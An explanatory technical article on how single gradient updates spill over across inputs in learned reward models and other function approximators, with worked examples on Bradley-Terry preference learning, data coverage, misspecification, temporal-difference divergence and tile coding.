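# How a single update spreads through learned reward models and other function approximators

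## Why a reward model cannot change one estimate alone

A function approximator is a model that computes estimates for many inputs from a smaller set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Linear regressions, decision trees and neural networks are function approximators. Because many inputs share parameters, adjusting the parameters to correct the estimate for one input also changes the estimates for others.

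A reward model is a function approximator, today usually a neural network, that scores how good a response or a behaviour is. Developers train it on human or other feedback and then use its scores to train a language model or a robot. Because it is a function approximator, correcting its score for one response also shifts its scores for many others, including some that no person has ever looked at. This side effect is an obvious possible cause of reward models' mistakes, but there are others, such as careless or conflicting human judgements. How much of the error it explains is an empirical question.

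### From a lookup table to shared parameters

The simplest way to store estimates is a lookup table with one entry per input. Suppose an entry is 2, a new observation gives a target of 6, and the learning rule moves the entry a quarter of the way toward its target. The entry becomes 3, and the other entries don't change. Sutton and Barto (2018) call such estimates decoupled in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards.

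Tables fail when there are too many inputs to visit. Sutton and Barto point out that there are far more possible camera images than atoms in the universe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and fragments of words), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. A table that large would need too much memory and too much data to fill, and almost every input encountered in use will not have appeared in training. For those inputs, the table just returns its initial value.

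Sutton and Barto's simplest remedy is to make inputs share entries. Their example is a random walk along a row of 1,000 positions, called states. The walker starts in the middle and jumps at each step to a random state up to 100 places to the left or right. The reward is −1 for leaving the row at the left end and +1 for leaving at the right. The task is to estimate each state's value, which is the total reward expected from there on. A table would need 1,000 entries. Sutton and Barto instead divide the row into ten groups of 100 and keep one number per group, so a correction at state 1 moves the estimates for states 2 to 100 by the same amount.

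Most function approximators share parameters less coarsely, through features. A feature is a measured or learned property of an input that the model uses to compute its estimate. The grouped walk has ten features, each recording whether the state is in a given group. A feature of a text might be its length or whether it contains an apology. A linear model multiplies each feature by a parameter, called its weight, and adds up the results. When two inputs share some features but not others, part of a correction to one estimate carries over to the other. A neural network also adjusts the features during training, which makes the overlap much harder to see from outside.

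Training usually proceeds by gradient steps. The algorithm computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the error on the current example, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces that error fastest. One such change, for one example or one small batch, is an update. Sutton and Barto explain why the steps are small even when a larger one could remove the error on the example entirely. Nobody expects a model with limited parameters to get every input right, so the goal is to balance the errors across examples, and fully correcting each example in turn would never achieve that balance.

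### The price of generalising

Sutton and Barto add that, with far more states than weights, making one estimate more accurate invariably makes others less accurate. This is true of a model that has already reached the best balance among its errors, but not of the whole of training. Early on, a single update can improve thousands of estimates at once, which is the reason for sharing parameters. Very large networks still have the problem. Such a network may have more parameters than training examples and fit every example exactly, but it has far fewer than 10^470 parameters, and its scores for responses outside the training set still depend on what it learned from the responses inside.

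In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a small environment in which the sharing only does damage. It has two rooms, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. In the first, the agent (the learning program) should go from the top-left corner to the bottom-right as fast as possible, and in the second it should do the reverse. The agent receives its position and the room number, so it has all the information it needs to treat the two rooms separately. One third of the way through training, the experimenters moved it from the first room to the second.

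Liu and colleagues compared an agent that stored its value estimates in a neural network with a linear learner that used tile coding, a fixed set of features that mark which cells of several overlapping grids contain the input. The neural network agent lost all its skill in the first room as it trained in the second. In their tile coding, the two rooms had no features in common, and the linear learner's performance in the first room stayed high.

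The comparison is clean, but it favours separate features because the right behaviour in one room is wrong in the other, so there was little worth carrying over. If the rooms had been alike, the learner with separate features would still have had to learn the second from scratch. The collapse also resulted from a long run of updates in one room with none in the other. Training on a mix of both rooms would have corrected the network each time it drifted.

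### Reward models and preference pairs

In the random walk, the rules fix the reward for each exit. For many tasks people care about, such as writing a good summary, nobody can write such a rule, so developers learn the reward from people's judgments. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the usual ways to collect these judgments. People can rate each output, rank several outputs, or pick the better of two. Picking the better of two is among the simplest and most common methods, and it yields a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

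The usual way to turn such pairs into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to response y on prompt x, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The model sets the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

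and the Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13 and the gradient step is also larger.

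Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 7 means nothing by itself. If training on one prompt raises the scores of both responses to another prompt by 3 points, the predicted preference between them stays the same. The update does damage when it changes the two scores by different amounts and the gap between them shrinks or reverses.

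A preference pair also leaves open why one response won. In Zhao's example of two answers to a medical question, the chosen answer is more cautious, and the rejected one is shorter and omits a critical caveat. The label records only which answer won, not how much the rater cared about caution or brevity. Suppose a model has one feature for caution and another for length. The update from this pair raises the weights on both, because the chosen answer was also longer. Long answers on very different subjects then score higher without being any better. Other pairs may correct this later if the training data include short answers that beat long ones.

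### Rewards and values

Much of the research on how updates spread concerns value functions, which differ from reward models. A reward function assigns a number to what is happening now. A value function estimates total future reward, usually giving later rewards less weight, and its estimate depends on how the agent will behave. In a board game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, a strong mid-game position has a reward of 0 and a value close to 1.

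The distinction between rewards and values is easier to miss with language models. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the reward model is a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) that produces an output at every token of the response. The outputs at the earlier tokens could in principle serve as forecasts for an unfinished response, which would make them values. The standard recipe discards them in both training and use, and keeps only the output at the final token, which scores the whole response.

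Findings about value functions apply only partly to reward models. Both kinds of model share parameters across inputs in the same way, so measuring how an update spreads in one is informative about the other. But value functions are often trained by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for each state toward the reward just received plus the model's own estimate for the next state. An update that disturbs the next state's estimate therefore also disturbs a future training target, and the error can compound. When a reward model is trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, the labels don't change as the model does, so instability in value functions is weak evidence that reward models will be unstable too.

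### Spillover and interference

Spillover is the change an update makes to the estimates for inputs that were not used to compute the update. It can make these estimates better or worse, and spillover that makes them worse is called interference.

The word "interference" has two senses in the literature. Liu and colleagues use it for harm, counting an update as interfering at a given state and action if it increases the squared expected error there. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, use it for all spillover, good or bad. They define it as the inner product of the gradients for two examples, which is positive when a step that reduces the error on one example also reduces it on the other, and negative when the step increases it. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) falls somewhere between, since it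 applies the word to excessive generalisation but measures it by the alignment of gradients.

Papers use "interference" in different senses, and a reader who misses this can get a result backwards. Liu and colleagues use the term in a sense that makes low interference desirable. Bengio and colleagues describe a problem when they report that temporal-difference learning "easily leads to low-interference, under-generalizing parameters", because their networks were memorising and learned too little about one state from another.

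Even if interference means only harmful effects, whether an update interferes depends on what one measures. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that judging this requires specifying an objective, an update and a set of samples. For example, an update might make a reward model's scores more accurate for common requests and less accurate for rare ones. This is an improvement if requests are weighted by how often they occur, but may well be interference if every kind of request counts equally.

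### One update, the error left over, and the error a system exploits

Evidence that an update changes a reward model's other estimates is not enough to show that the trained model is wrong, and showing that a system trained on it will misbehave takes further evidence still. People arguing about reward models often draw both conclusions without that evidence.

The effect of one update is the difference between all the model's estimates just before and just after it. In a linear model, one can derive this effect exactly and check it by hand. In a neural network, one has to measure it by taking a single gradient step and recomputing the estimates. Neither method can predict the estimates at the end of training, because thousands of later updates may cancel the change or add to it. Liu and colleagues therefore use one measure for a single update and others that summarise many.

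Residual error is the error that remains when training stops. In the grouped random walk, for example, the ten estimates form a staircase after 100,000 runs, while the true values lie almost on a straight line. In the leftmost group, the walker visits state 100 more than three times as often as state 1. The shared number therefore settles closer to the true value of state 100, and the estimate for state 1 remains too high however long training continues. Here we can trace the whole error to the sharing. That is rarely possible in a reward model, because the preference labels also reflect, as Zhao notes, ambiguous questions, tired raters and real disagreement about values. The most direct evidence comes from controlled training runs, in which an experimenter changes one thing about the data and compares the finished models. Studies with people add the messiness of real corrections. Audits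 of trained reward models show that errors exist in models people use, but a wrong score alone is not enough to identify its cause.

Exploited error is the part of the residual error that does harm once a system seeks out high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the problem to a mismatch, in that developers fit the reward to comparisons but then use it to train an agent. A reward that fits the comparisons well can still work badly in training. Imagine 1,000 responses to one prompt, which a reward model ranks perfectly except that it puts one poor response at the top. Out of 499,500 possible pairs it gets at most 999 wrong, so its accuracy on random pairs is at least 99.8 per cent. Yet a system that returns the highest-scoring of the 1,000 will return the poor response every time. Conversely, even large errors do no harm if they affect only responses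 that no system ever produces.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original language model. Zhao explains that this keeps the system near the kind of responses the reward model was trained on. Researchers test whether the penalty is enough in optimisation experiments, where they push the learned reward upward and track the true objective separately. If the true objective falls while the learned reward climbs, the experiment has demonstrated exploitation, but not that spillover produced the error, which could equally have come from a bad label.

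## What one update does in a linear model, and what many leave behind

In a linear model, the spillover from an update takes one line of arithmetic. Write φ(x) for the list of an input's features, called its feature vector, and w for the list of weights. The estimate is the inner product of the two lists, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results:

v(x) = w·φ(x)

Suppose training presents x with a target u. The prediction error is δ = u − v(x). For squared error, as Sutton and Barto derive, a gradient step adds a multiple of the feature vector to the weights:

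new w = w + α δ φ(x)

Here α is the step size. Now take any other input x′. Its features are the same as before, so its estimate can move only because the weights moved:

change in v(x′) = α × δ × φ(x)·φ(x′)

The spillover is the step size times the prediction error times the inner product of the two feature vectors. This inner product is the model's kernel, which measures how strongly an update on one input changes the estimate for another.

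### Sign, size and overshoot

Suppose an input x has features φ(x) = (1, 2, 0), the step size is 0.1, and the error is 4. The update adds (0.4, 0.8, 0) to the weights, which raises the estimate for x by 2. The estimate for an input with features (3, 0, 1) rises by 1.2, and the estimate for one with features (0, 0, 7) doesn't change. The estimate for an input with features (1, −1, 0) falls by 0.4, even though the estimate for x rose.

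Dividing the change at x′ by the change at x gives φ(x)·φ(x′) / (φ(x)·φ(x)), which is 0.6 for the input whose estimate rose by 1.2. This ratio doesn't depend on the step size or the error, so a smaller step does not make learning more local. It shrinks the changes at x and x′ in the same proportion. The ratio can also exceed 1. If x′ has the same features as x at twice the strength, its estimate changes twice as much as the estimate at x.

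There is no spillover when either the error or the inner product is zero. The inner product is zero when two inputs have no features in common, as in a lookup table, where each input has its own feature. It is also zero when the products of their features cancel, as with (1, 1) and (1, −1). In the grouped random walk, the inner product is 1 within a group and 0 across groups, and overlapping tiles give values in between. Many linear models also include a feature that always equals 1, so that an input whose other features are all zero can still have a nonzero estimate. This feature adds 1 to every inner product, so most updates change most estimates.

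The formula gives the size of the spillover but not whether it helps. The change at x′ reduces the error there if it moves the estimate toward the correct value by less than twice that error. To tell whether the spillover is interference, we therefore need to know the correct value at x′.

For x itself, the error after the update is

new δ = (1 − α φ(x)·φ(x)) δ

In the example φ(x)·φ(x) is 5, so a step size of 0.1 removes half the error and 0.2 removes all of it. With 0.3 the estimate overshoots the target but ends up closer than before. With 0.5 the error goes from 4 to −6, and repeating the update makes it grow without limit. Larger feature values make φ(x)·φ(x) larger, so they need smaller step sizes.

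### The formula for preference pairs

A preference pair supplies no target score. Write d for the difference between their feature vectors, chosen minus rejected, and p = σ(w·d) for the probability that the model currently gives to the person's choice. Differentiating the Bradley-Terry loss gives the update

new w = w + α (1 − p) d

and the score of any other response z then changes by α (1 − p) d·φ(z). The factor 1 − p does the work of the prediction error. It is 0.5 when the two responses tie, 0.12 when the chosen one already leads by 2 points, and 0.88 when it trails by 2. For another pair of responses with feature difference d′, the gap between the scores changes by α (1 − p) d·d′.

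Features on which the two responses agree cancel out of d, including the constant feature and every feature that depends only on the prompt. The update always widens the gap between the two responses' scores, but it may lower both. For example, if the chosen response has length 1, the rejected response has length 2 and they agree on every other feature, the update lowers the weight on length. Both scores then fall, and the rejected response's score falls twice as much.

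Overshooting works differently here because the label specifies which item in the pair should score higher, but not by how much. A bigger step therefore always lowers the loss on that pair. A step that is too big makes the model's predictions worse on other pairs and on repeated questions where people disagree.

Many real reward models work in nearly this way. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the explicit reward model, which applies a linear scoring layer to the hidden representation, the vector that a language model computes for a prompt and response. The formula above would be exact if developers trained only the scoring layer. They normally train the lower layers too, so the features change along with the weights, and the kernel of the whole network has to be measured.

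Suppose a reward model has two features, whether an answer is correct and whether it is long. Both weights start at zero and the step size is 1. In the first preference pair, a person prefers a long correct answer, (1, 1), to a short wrong one, (0, 0). The difference is (1, 1) and p is 0.5, so the weights become (0.5, 0.5). In the second pair, the person prefers a short correct answer, (1, 0), to a long wrong one, (0, 1). The difference is (1, −1) and the two answers have equal scores, so p is again 0.5 and the weights become (1, 0).

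| Answer | Features | Score after the first pair | Score after the second pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long and correct | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Short and correct | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Long and wrong | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Short and wrong | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

After the first pair, a long wrong answer scores the same as a short correct one, because the two answers in that pair differed in both correctness and length and the update split the credit equally between the two features. If the second feature measured length instead of only marking an answer as long or short, a wrong answer of length 2 would score 1 and beat the short correct answer. Audits would have to determine whether real reward models score length too highly. The second pair removes the problem completely, and would do so in either order, because the inner product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is zero, so neither update changes the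 gap that the other sets.

### When later updates cancel the spillover

The second pair cancelled the spillover from the first because it varied correctness and length in opposite directions. If training keeps alternating between the two pairs, the weight on length goes 0.5, 0, 0.27, 0, 0.18, 0, while the weight on correctness goes 0.5, 1, 1.27, 1.54, 1.71, 1.89. Each update on the first pair raises the weight on length, and the next update on the second pair returns it to zero.

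After 1,000 repetitions of the first pair alone, both weights are about 3.8, and a long wrong answer still ties with a short correct one. Every update is a multiple of (1, 1), so it changes both weights by the same amount and they stay equal. In general, if the two answers in every training pair match along some direction in feature space, training doesn't change the weights' component in that direction. If the starting weights were random, that part of the reward therefore stays random however long training lasts.

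When the feature vectors overlap, cancelling takes several passes. For example, using squared error again, suppose input a has features (1, 1) and target 1, and input b has features (1, 0) and target 0. The weights start at zero and the step size is 0.5. The first update on a corrects its estimate but raises the estimate for b to 0.5. An update on b then halves the error there and lowers the estimate for a to 0.75. As the updates alternate, the error at b after the next two updates on a is 0.375 and then 0.28, shrinking by a quarter each round. The weights approach (0, 1), which fits both inputs exactly.

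This depends on some setting of the weights fitting every target. If none does, the updates keep pulling against each other and the weights settle at a compromise. Sutton and Barto note that a linear model with squared error has only one best compromise, or one set of equally good ones, and that gradient steps reach it if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The order of the examples therefore has no lasting effect. The final weights depend on the features, the labels and the mix of examples, and also on the starting weights in any direction along which the data never varied.

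### Coverage

Real data usually vary a lot in some directions and very little, though rarely not at all, in others. How much they vary in a direction is called coverage. Suppose a developer has 100 preference pairs. In 99 of them, the chosen answer is both correct and long and the rejected one is neither, so the difference is (1, 1). In the last pair, the difference is (1, −1). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each pair gives a noisy measurement of the true reward gap instead of just a preference, and that the developer fits the weights by least squares.

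Each of the 99 pairs measures the sum of the two weights, and the last pair measures their difference. If one reading has noise of variance 1, the sum has a variance of 1/99, since it averages 99 readings. The difference has a variance of 1, since it rests on one. In matrix form, adding up the products d dᵀ over the data gives

[[100, 98], [98, 100]]

which has eigenvalues 198 along (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). The variance of the fitted weights in each direction is the noise variance divided by the eigenvalue, so it is 99 times larger along (1, −1).

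That model will do very well on a test set resembling its training data, but badly at choosing between a short correct answer and a long wrong one, because that choice depends entirely on the poorly measured difference. Splitting the 100 pairs evenly would have cut the variance of the difference from 1 to 0.02 and raised the variance of the sum only from 0.01 to 0.02. Training for more passes over the existing pairs would have changed neither variance, because the noise is in the labels.

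When the data are preferences instead of numerical readings, each pair's weight is proportional to p(1 − p). A pair of evenly matched answers has a weight of 0.25, and a pair in which the better answer leads by 2 points has a weight of 0.105, so lopsided comparisons provide less information about the size of a gap.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a general version. They assume that the true reward is linear in known, fixed features and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let Σ be the average of d dᵀ over n comparisons, k the number of features, ŵ the fitted weights and w* the true ones. When Σ is invertible, with probability at least 1 − ε,

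(ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w*) ≤ C × (k + log(1/ε)) / n

where C depends on how large the rewards can be. The left-hand side is the squared error in the weights, counted in each direction in proportion to how much the data vary there. In the example, Σ has eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02, so the same bound permits a squared error 99 times larger along (1, −1).

A small error under this bound is compatible with a large mistake about an unusual pair, because the bound weights errors by the data. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025), which treats the case where only a few features matter, measures error the same way and points out that the resulting rates don't depend on the data distribution. This is because the measure gives errors less weight wherever the data are thin.

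Thin coverage matters only when it affects reward differences that someone will use. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a prompt with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing these responses gives no information about the weight on the first feature, but that weight isn't needed to rank them because both have the same value for that feature. They therefore subtract the same reference vector from every feature vector before checking whether the data cover the responses of interest, and suggest the most common feature vector in the data as a good choice.

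They also derive a rule that the next pair people compare should be the one with the largest dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d. With the 100 pairs above, that quantity is about 1 for another (1, 1) comparison and 100 for another (1, −1).

Zhu and colleagues prove a worse result for the system that uses the reward. They construct a problem with four possible actions in which always taking the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, for any number of comparisons n above one. A cautious method, which ranks actions by the lowest reward still consistent with the data, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The first method incurs its loss when an estimate rests on little evidence and happens to come out high. The construction proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

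Thin coverage also affects lookup tables, and in one respect it affects them more than linear models. Zhu and colleagues observe that when each response has its own separate score, the scores are determined only if the comparisons link all the responses into one connected graph. In the correct-and-long example, the two comparisons link the four answers into two separate pairs, so a table trained on them couldn't be used to predict whether a long correct answer beats a long wrong one. The linear model can, because it gives correctness the same weight in every answer. This spillover is useful, but it is only as reliable as the features.

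Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) extend this work in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, finding that connectivity and margin (how decisively one response beats another) govern how many comparisons a model needs. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) considers the case with features, where the graph argument no longer applies directly. It seeks a condition that applies to any fixed collection of comparisons, however unevenly their directions are spread in feature space. This is closer to a developer's situation, since developers have usually paid for their comparisons before anyone analyses them.

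### When no setting of the weights fits

The theory so far assumes that some setting of the weights would reproduce people's preferences. When none does, statisticians call the model misspecified, and what it learns depends on the mix of training examples, even with unlimited data.

In Sutton and Barto's pole-balancing example, a high angular velocity is bad when the pole is leaning far over but may be good when it is nearly upright and righting itself. A linear model with separate features for angle and velocity can't express this, because velocity has the same weight at every angle.

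Length in a reward model can behave the same way. Suppose people prefer the longer answer 80 per cent of the time on essay prompts and 20 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the model has a single weight for length. If 90 per cent of the comparisons concern essays, the best fit predicts that the longer answer wins 74 per cent of the time on every prompt, which corresponds to a weight of 1.05. That prediction is a little low for essays and badly wrong for yes-or-no questions. If the comparisons are split evenly between the two kinds of prompt, the best weight is 0.

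At the best fit, the updates continue but cancel out. Each essay comparison raises the weight by an average of 0.06 (0.80 minus 0.74), and each yes-or-no comparison lowers it by an average of 0.54, but there are nine times as many essay comparisons. The spillover from essays onto yes-or-no questions is permanent because there are too few opposing updates to undo it. In this example, the error comes entirely from sharing a weight, since adding a feature for "long answer to a yes-or-no question" would let the model fit both kinds of prompt exactly.

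Pukdee and colleagues prove the general rule that, in the limit of unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair of responses weighted by how often the data compare it. If some setting of the model fits perfectly, the weighting doesn't affect the predictions for any pair that appears in the data. If none does, training favours accuracy on common comparisons over rare ones.

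More flexible features remove one kind of misspecification but leave another. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) consider a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others. Even this model fails if preferences run in a circle, because no set of scores can put response A above B, B above C and C above A. The paper shows how such a circle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. Three raters each rank the three responses, but their rankings differ so that two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

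Munos and colleagues first show that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the training data. They then prove (Theorem 2) that if the fit gets any individual pair wrong, some other way of sampling the same responses leads to different reward gaps. They prove this by making one of the two responses in that pair more frequent. The old scores then no longer reproduce the average win rates, so the best fit must change.

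In the three-rater case, sampling A, B and C equally often gives all three the same reward. Changing how often each is sampled changes the rewards, even if no rater changes an opinion. If B is sampled twice as often as each of the others, A's reward rises, because A usually beats B, and C's falls. The fitted rewards are about 0.17 for A, 0 for B and −0.17 for C, so the model predicts that people prefer A to C 58 per cent of the time, although two thirds prefer C. Sampling C twice as often instead gives B the highest reward, and sampling A twice as often gives C the highest.

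This error comes from summarising preferences in one number per response. Shared features didn't cause it, since every response had its own score. Munos and colleagues propose training a model that takes both responses and predicts the preference directly, which they say essentially doesn't depend on the sampling distribution. That holds for a model flexible enough to fit every pair. But a neural network trained on limited data still shares parameters between pairs, so an update on one comparison will move its predictions for others.

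Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that rules out circles. If one process generates the chosen responses and a separate process generates the rejected ones, independently given the prompt, a Bradley-Terry reward always fits. The fitted reward is

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) )

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that each process produces y. Developers can arrange this by pairing the outputs of a strong model with those of a weak one. But the reward then measures how typical a response is of the strong model compared with the weak one. Suppose the strong model writes long answers 80 per cent of the time and the weak one 40 per cent. Judged on length alone, a long answer earns log 2, or 0.69, and a short one earns log(1/3), or −1.10. A lookup table would learn the same preference for length, so an audit that finds such a preference in a reward model has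 not thereby found spillover.

Errors in the features can also make a learned reward wrong, and collecting more labels doesn't correct for them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies an agent that can't fully observe its situation and has to compute its features from an approximate belief about it. In a simulation with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 reward features, more comparisons reduced the statistical part of the reward error but not the part caused by a fixed error in the beliefs. Larger belief errors generally led to larger reward errors.

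### When an update moves its own target

In temporal-difference learning, unlike in every case so far, updating the weights also changes the targets, because each target includes the model's own estimate of the next state's value.

Sutton and Barto show the danger with a single weight w and two states. The first has feature 1 and the second has feature 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. The first state always leads to the second with a reward of 0. With a discount of 0.9 (each later reward counts for nine tenths as much as one a step earlier), the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w, or 1.8w. The error is 1.8w − w = 0.8w, and a step size of 0.1 gives

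new w = w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w

If w starts at 10, the first state has an estimate of 10 and a target of 18, and the update raises w to 10.8. But this also raises the second state's estimate from 20 to 21.6, which lifts the target to 19.44, so the error grows from 8 to 8.64. After 100 repetitions of the same transition, w is about 22,000. If every reward in the task is 0, the true values are also 0, and the model could represent them exactly with w = 0.

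The runaway follows from the one-step formula. The second state's feature is twice the first's, so each update moves its estimate twice as far. After discounting, the target moves 1.8 times as far as the first state's estimate. With any discount above 0.5, the target moves farther than the estimate, and a smaller step size slows the runaway without preventing it. Sutton and Barto call such methods semi-gradient methods because the update includes the weights' effect on the estimate but not their effect on the target.

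Updates on the second state would normally stop this. Suppose the second state ends the episode with a reward of 0. Its target is 0, its error is −2w, and an update there multiplies w by 0.6. An agent that goes through both states in turn multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, about 0.65, on each trip, so w shrinks toward its correct value of 0. w still shrinks with one update on the second state for every six on the first, but it grows with one for every seven. It therefore diverges only if the first transition is heavily overrepresented in the training data. That happens in off-policy training, where the agent learns about one way of behaving from data produced by another.

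Unlike the two-state case, which is only a fragment of a task, Baird's counterexample is a complete task, with seven states, eight weights and a reward of 0 on every transition. The features can represent the true values exactly, yet the weights grow without limit for any positive step size. This happens even when the algorithm updates all the states together using exact averages, so random sampling is not the cause. Updating states as often as the policy under evaluation visits them fixes the problem. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that linear temporal-difference learning then converges, given suitably shrinking step sizes. The final mean squared error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest that the features allow, where γ is the discount. For a discount of 0.9 that is a factor of ten, so convergence does not guarantee accurate values.

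Sutton and Barto trace the danger to what they call the deadly triad: function approximation, targets built from the model's own estimates, and off-policy training. Training can be made safe if any one of the three is absent. A reward model fitted to a fixed set of preference pairs uses function approximation, and its training responses often come from a different language model than the one it will later score. But its targets are fixed labels, so if an update on one pair worsens the prediction for another, the next update on that second pair still moves its prediction toward the same label.

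In a linear reward model with fixed labels, the Bradley-Terry loss is a fixed, bowl-shaped function of the weights, and a small enough step on the whole data set always lowers it. For the 100 preference pairs in the coverage example, any step size below about 4 is small enough. When the labels never conflict, the weights can still grow forever, as they did when training repeated the first correct-and-long pair, but they grow more and more slowly. A thousand repetitions of that pair brought the weights to 3.8, whereas a thousand repetitions of the two-state transition would multiply w by more than 10³³.

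This protection lasts as long as the labels don't depend on the scores. If developers let the reward model label new pairs for its own training, spillover could again alter the targets. Fresh human labels avoid that, but when the new pairs come from a language model trained on the current reward, each round changes which responses people compare. A misspecified reward model will then settle on a different best fit each round, for the reason Munos and colleagues give, even if the labellers' preferences stay the same.

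## Coarse coding and tile coding, worked through with numbers

In coarse coding and tile coding, every feature is either 1 or 0. The inner product that determines the spillover in a linear model is therefore the number of active features two inputs share, so one can trace an update through the whole model by counting shared features.

Sutton and Barto introduce coarse coding with a picture of overlapping circles on a plane. Each input is a point in the plane, and each circle is a feature that equals 1 for points inside it and 0 for the rest. The area inside the circle is the feature's receptive field. An update at one point changes the weights of all the circles that contain it, so the estimate changes everywhere inside those circles. The change is largest at points that share the most circles with the updated point, and it spreads farther when the circles are larger.

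Tile coding arranges the receptive fields in grids called tilings. Each tiling divides the input space into tiles that don't overlap, and a single tiling works like the grouped random walk. Tile coding uses several tilings, each shifted by a fraction of a tile. Every input falls in exactly one tile of each tiling, so the number of active features always equals the number of tilings, n. This makes the step size easy to choose, because 1/n corrects the whole error on an example and 1/(10n) corrects a tenth of it.

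### Albus's robot controller

Albus (1975) developed tile coding for robot arms in *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*. The right signal for each joint depends on the positions, speeds and loads of most of the other joints, and he argued that computers could not solve the full equations fast enough. His controller instead uses a kind of table, in which the input selects a set of memory locations and the output is the sum of the numbers they hold. He named it the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller, or CMAC, after the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement.

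Albus started from the perceptron, an early neural network with adjustable weights on a layer of fixed on-off features. In the classical perceptron, each input activates a large share of the features, so almost any two inputs have some active features in common. A robot arm needs similar signals in nearby positions, but the right signal in one position gives no information about the right signal in a distant one. Albus therefore had each input activate at most about one feature in a hundred, and arranged the features so that two inputs share fewer of them as the distance between the inputs grows, and eventually none. He called the effect of this overlap "generalization" when two inputs needed the same output and "learning interference" when they needed different ones.

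The name "coarse coding" came later, from Geoffrey Hinton's work in the 1980s on distributed representations, in which many broadly tuned units together represent each item and each unit helps represent many items.

In a later retrospective on *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, Albus wrote that CMAC had a modest impact at first because research on neural networks had largely stopped by 1975. Interest picked up from about 1990, partly because CMAC typically learned at least ten times faster than neural networks trained by backpropagation.

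### One update, cell by cell

Suppose the inputs lie along a line, the tiles are 0.4 wide, and there are four tilings, each shifted by 0.1 from the one before. The tile edges cut the line into cells 0.1 wide. Two inputs in the same cell lie in the same four tiles, so the model always gives them the same estimate. Inputs in neighbouring cells share three tiles, those two cells apart share two, and those four cells apart share none.

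All the weights start at zero. The first training example is an input in cell A with a target of 1. The error is 1 and the step size is 1/4, so the weight of each of the four active tiles rises by 0.25. The estimate for cell A is the sum of those weights, so it rises to 1.00. The estimates rise to 0.75 in the cells at a distance of 0.1, 0.50 at 0.2, and 0.25 at 0.3, and stay at 0 at 0.4. This one example changes the estimates in seven cells, including six that had no training examples.

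If the true value is 1 throughout the neighbourhood, all seven estimates have improved. But suppose the true value in cell B, immediately to the right of A, is −1. The update moved B's estimate from 0 to 0.75, so its error grew from 1 to 1.75.

The next training input is in cell B, with a target of −1. Each of B's four tile weights falls by a quarter of the 1.75 error, or 0.4375. Cell A shares three of those tiles, so its estimate falls by 1.3125, from 1 to −0.3125. A's error is now larger than before any training.

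### Why repeating the two examples works

| Position relative to A | After the update on A | After the update on B | After many alternations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.75 | −0.13 | 1 |
| 0 (cell A) | 1.00 | −0.31 | 1 |
| +0.1 (cell B) | 0.75 | −1.00 | −1 |
| +0.2 | 0.50 | −0.81 | −1 |
| +0.3 | 0.25 | −0.63 | −1 |
| +0.4 | 0.00 | −0.44 | −1 |

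If training keeps alternating between A and B, each update corrects one cell completely and moves the other by three quarters as much. Each update therefore multiplies the remaining error by 0.75, taking it from 1.75 to 1.31, then 0.98, then 0.74. After 19 updates it is below 0.01.

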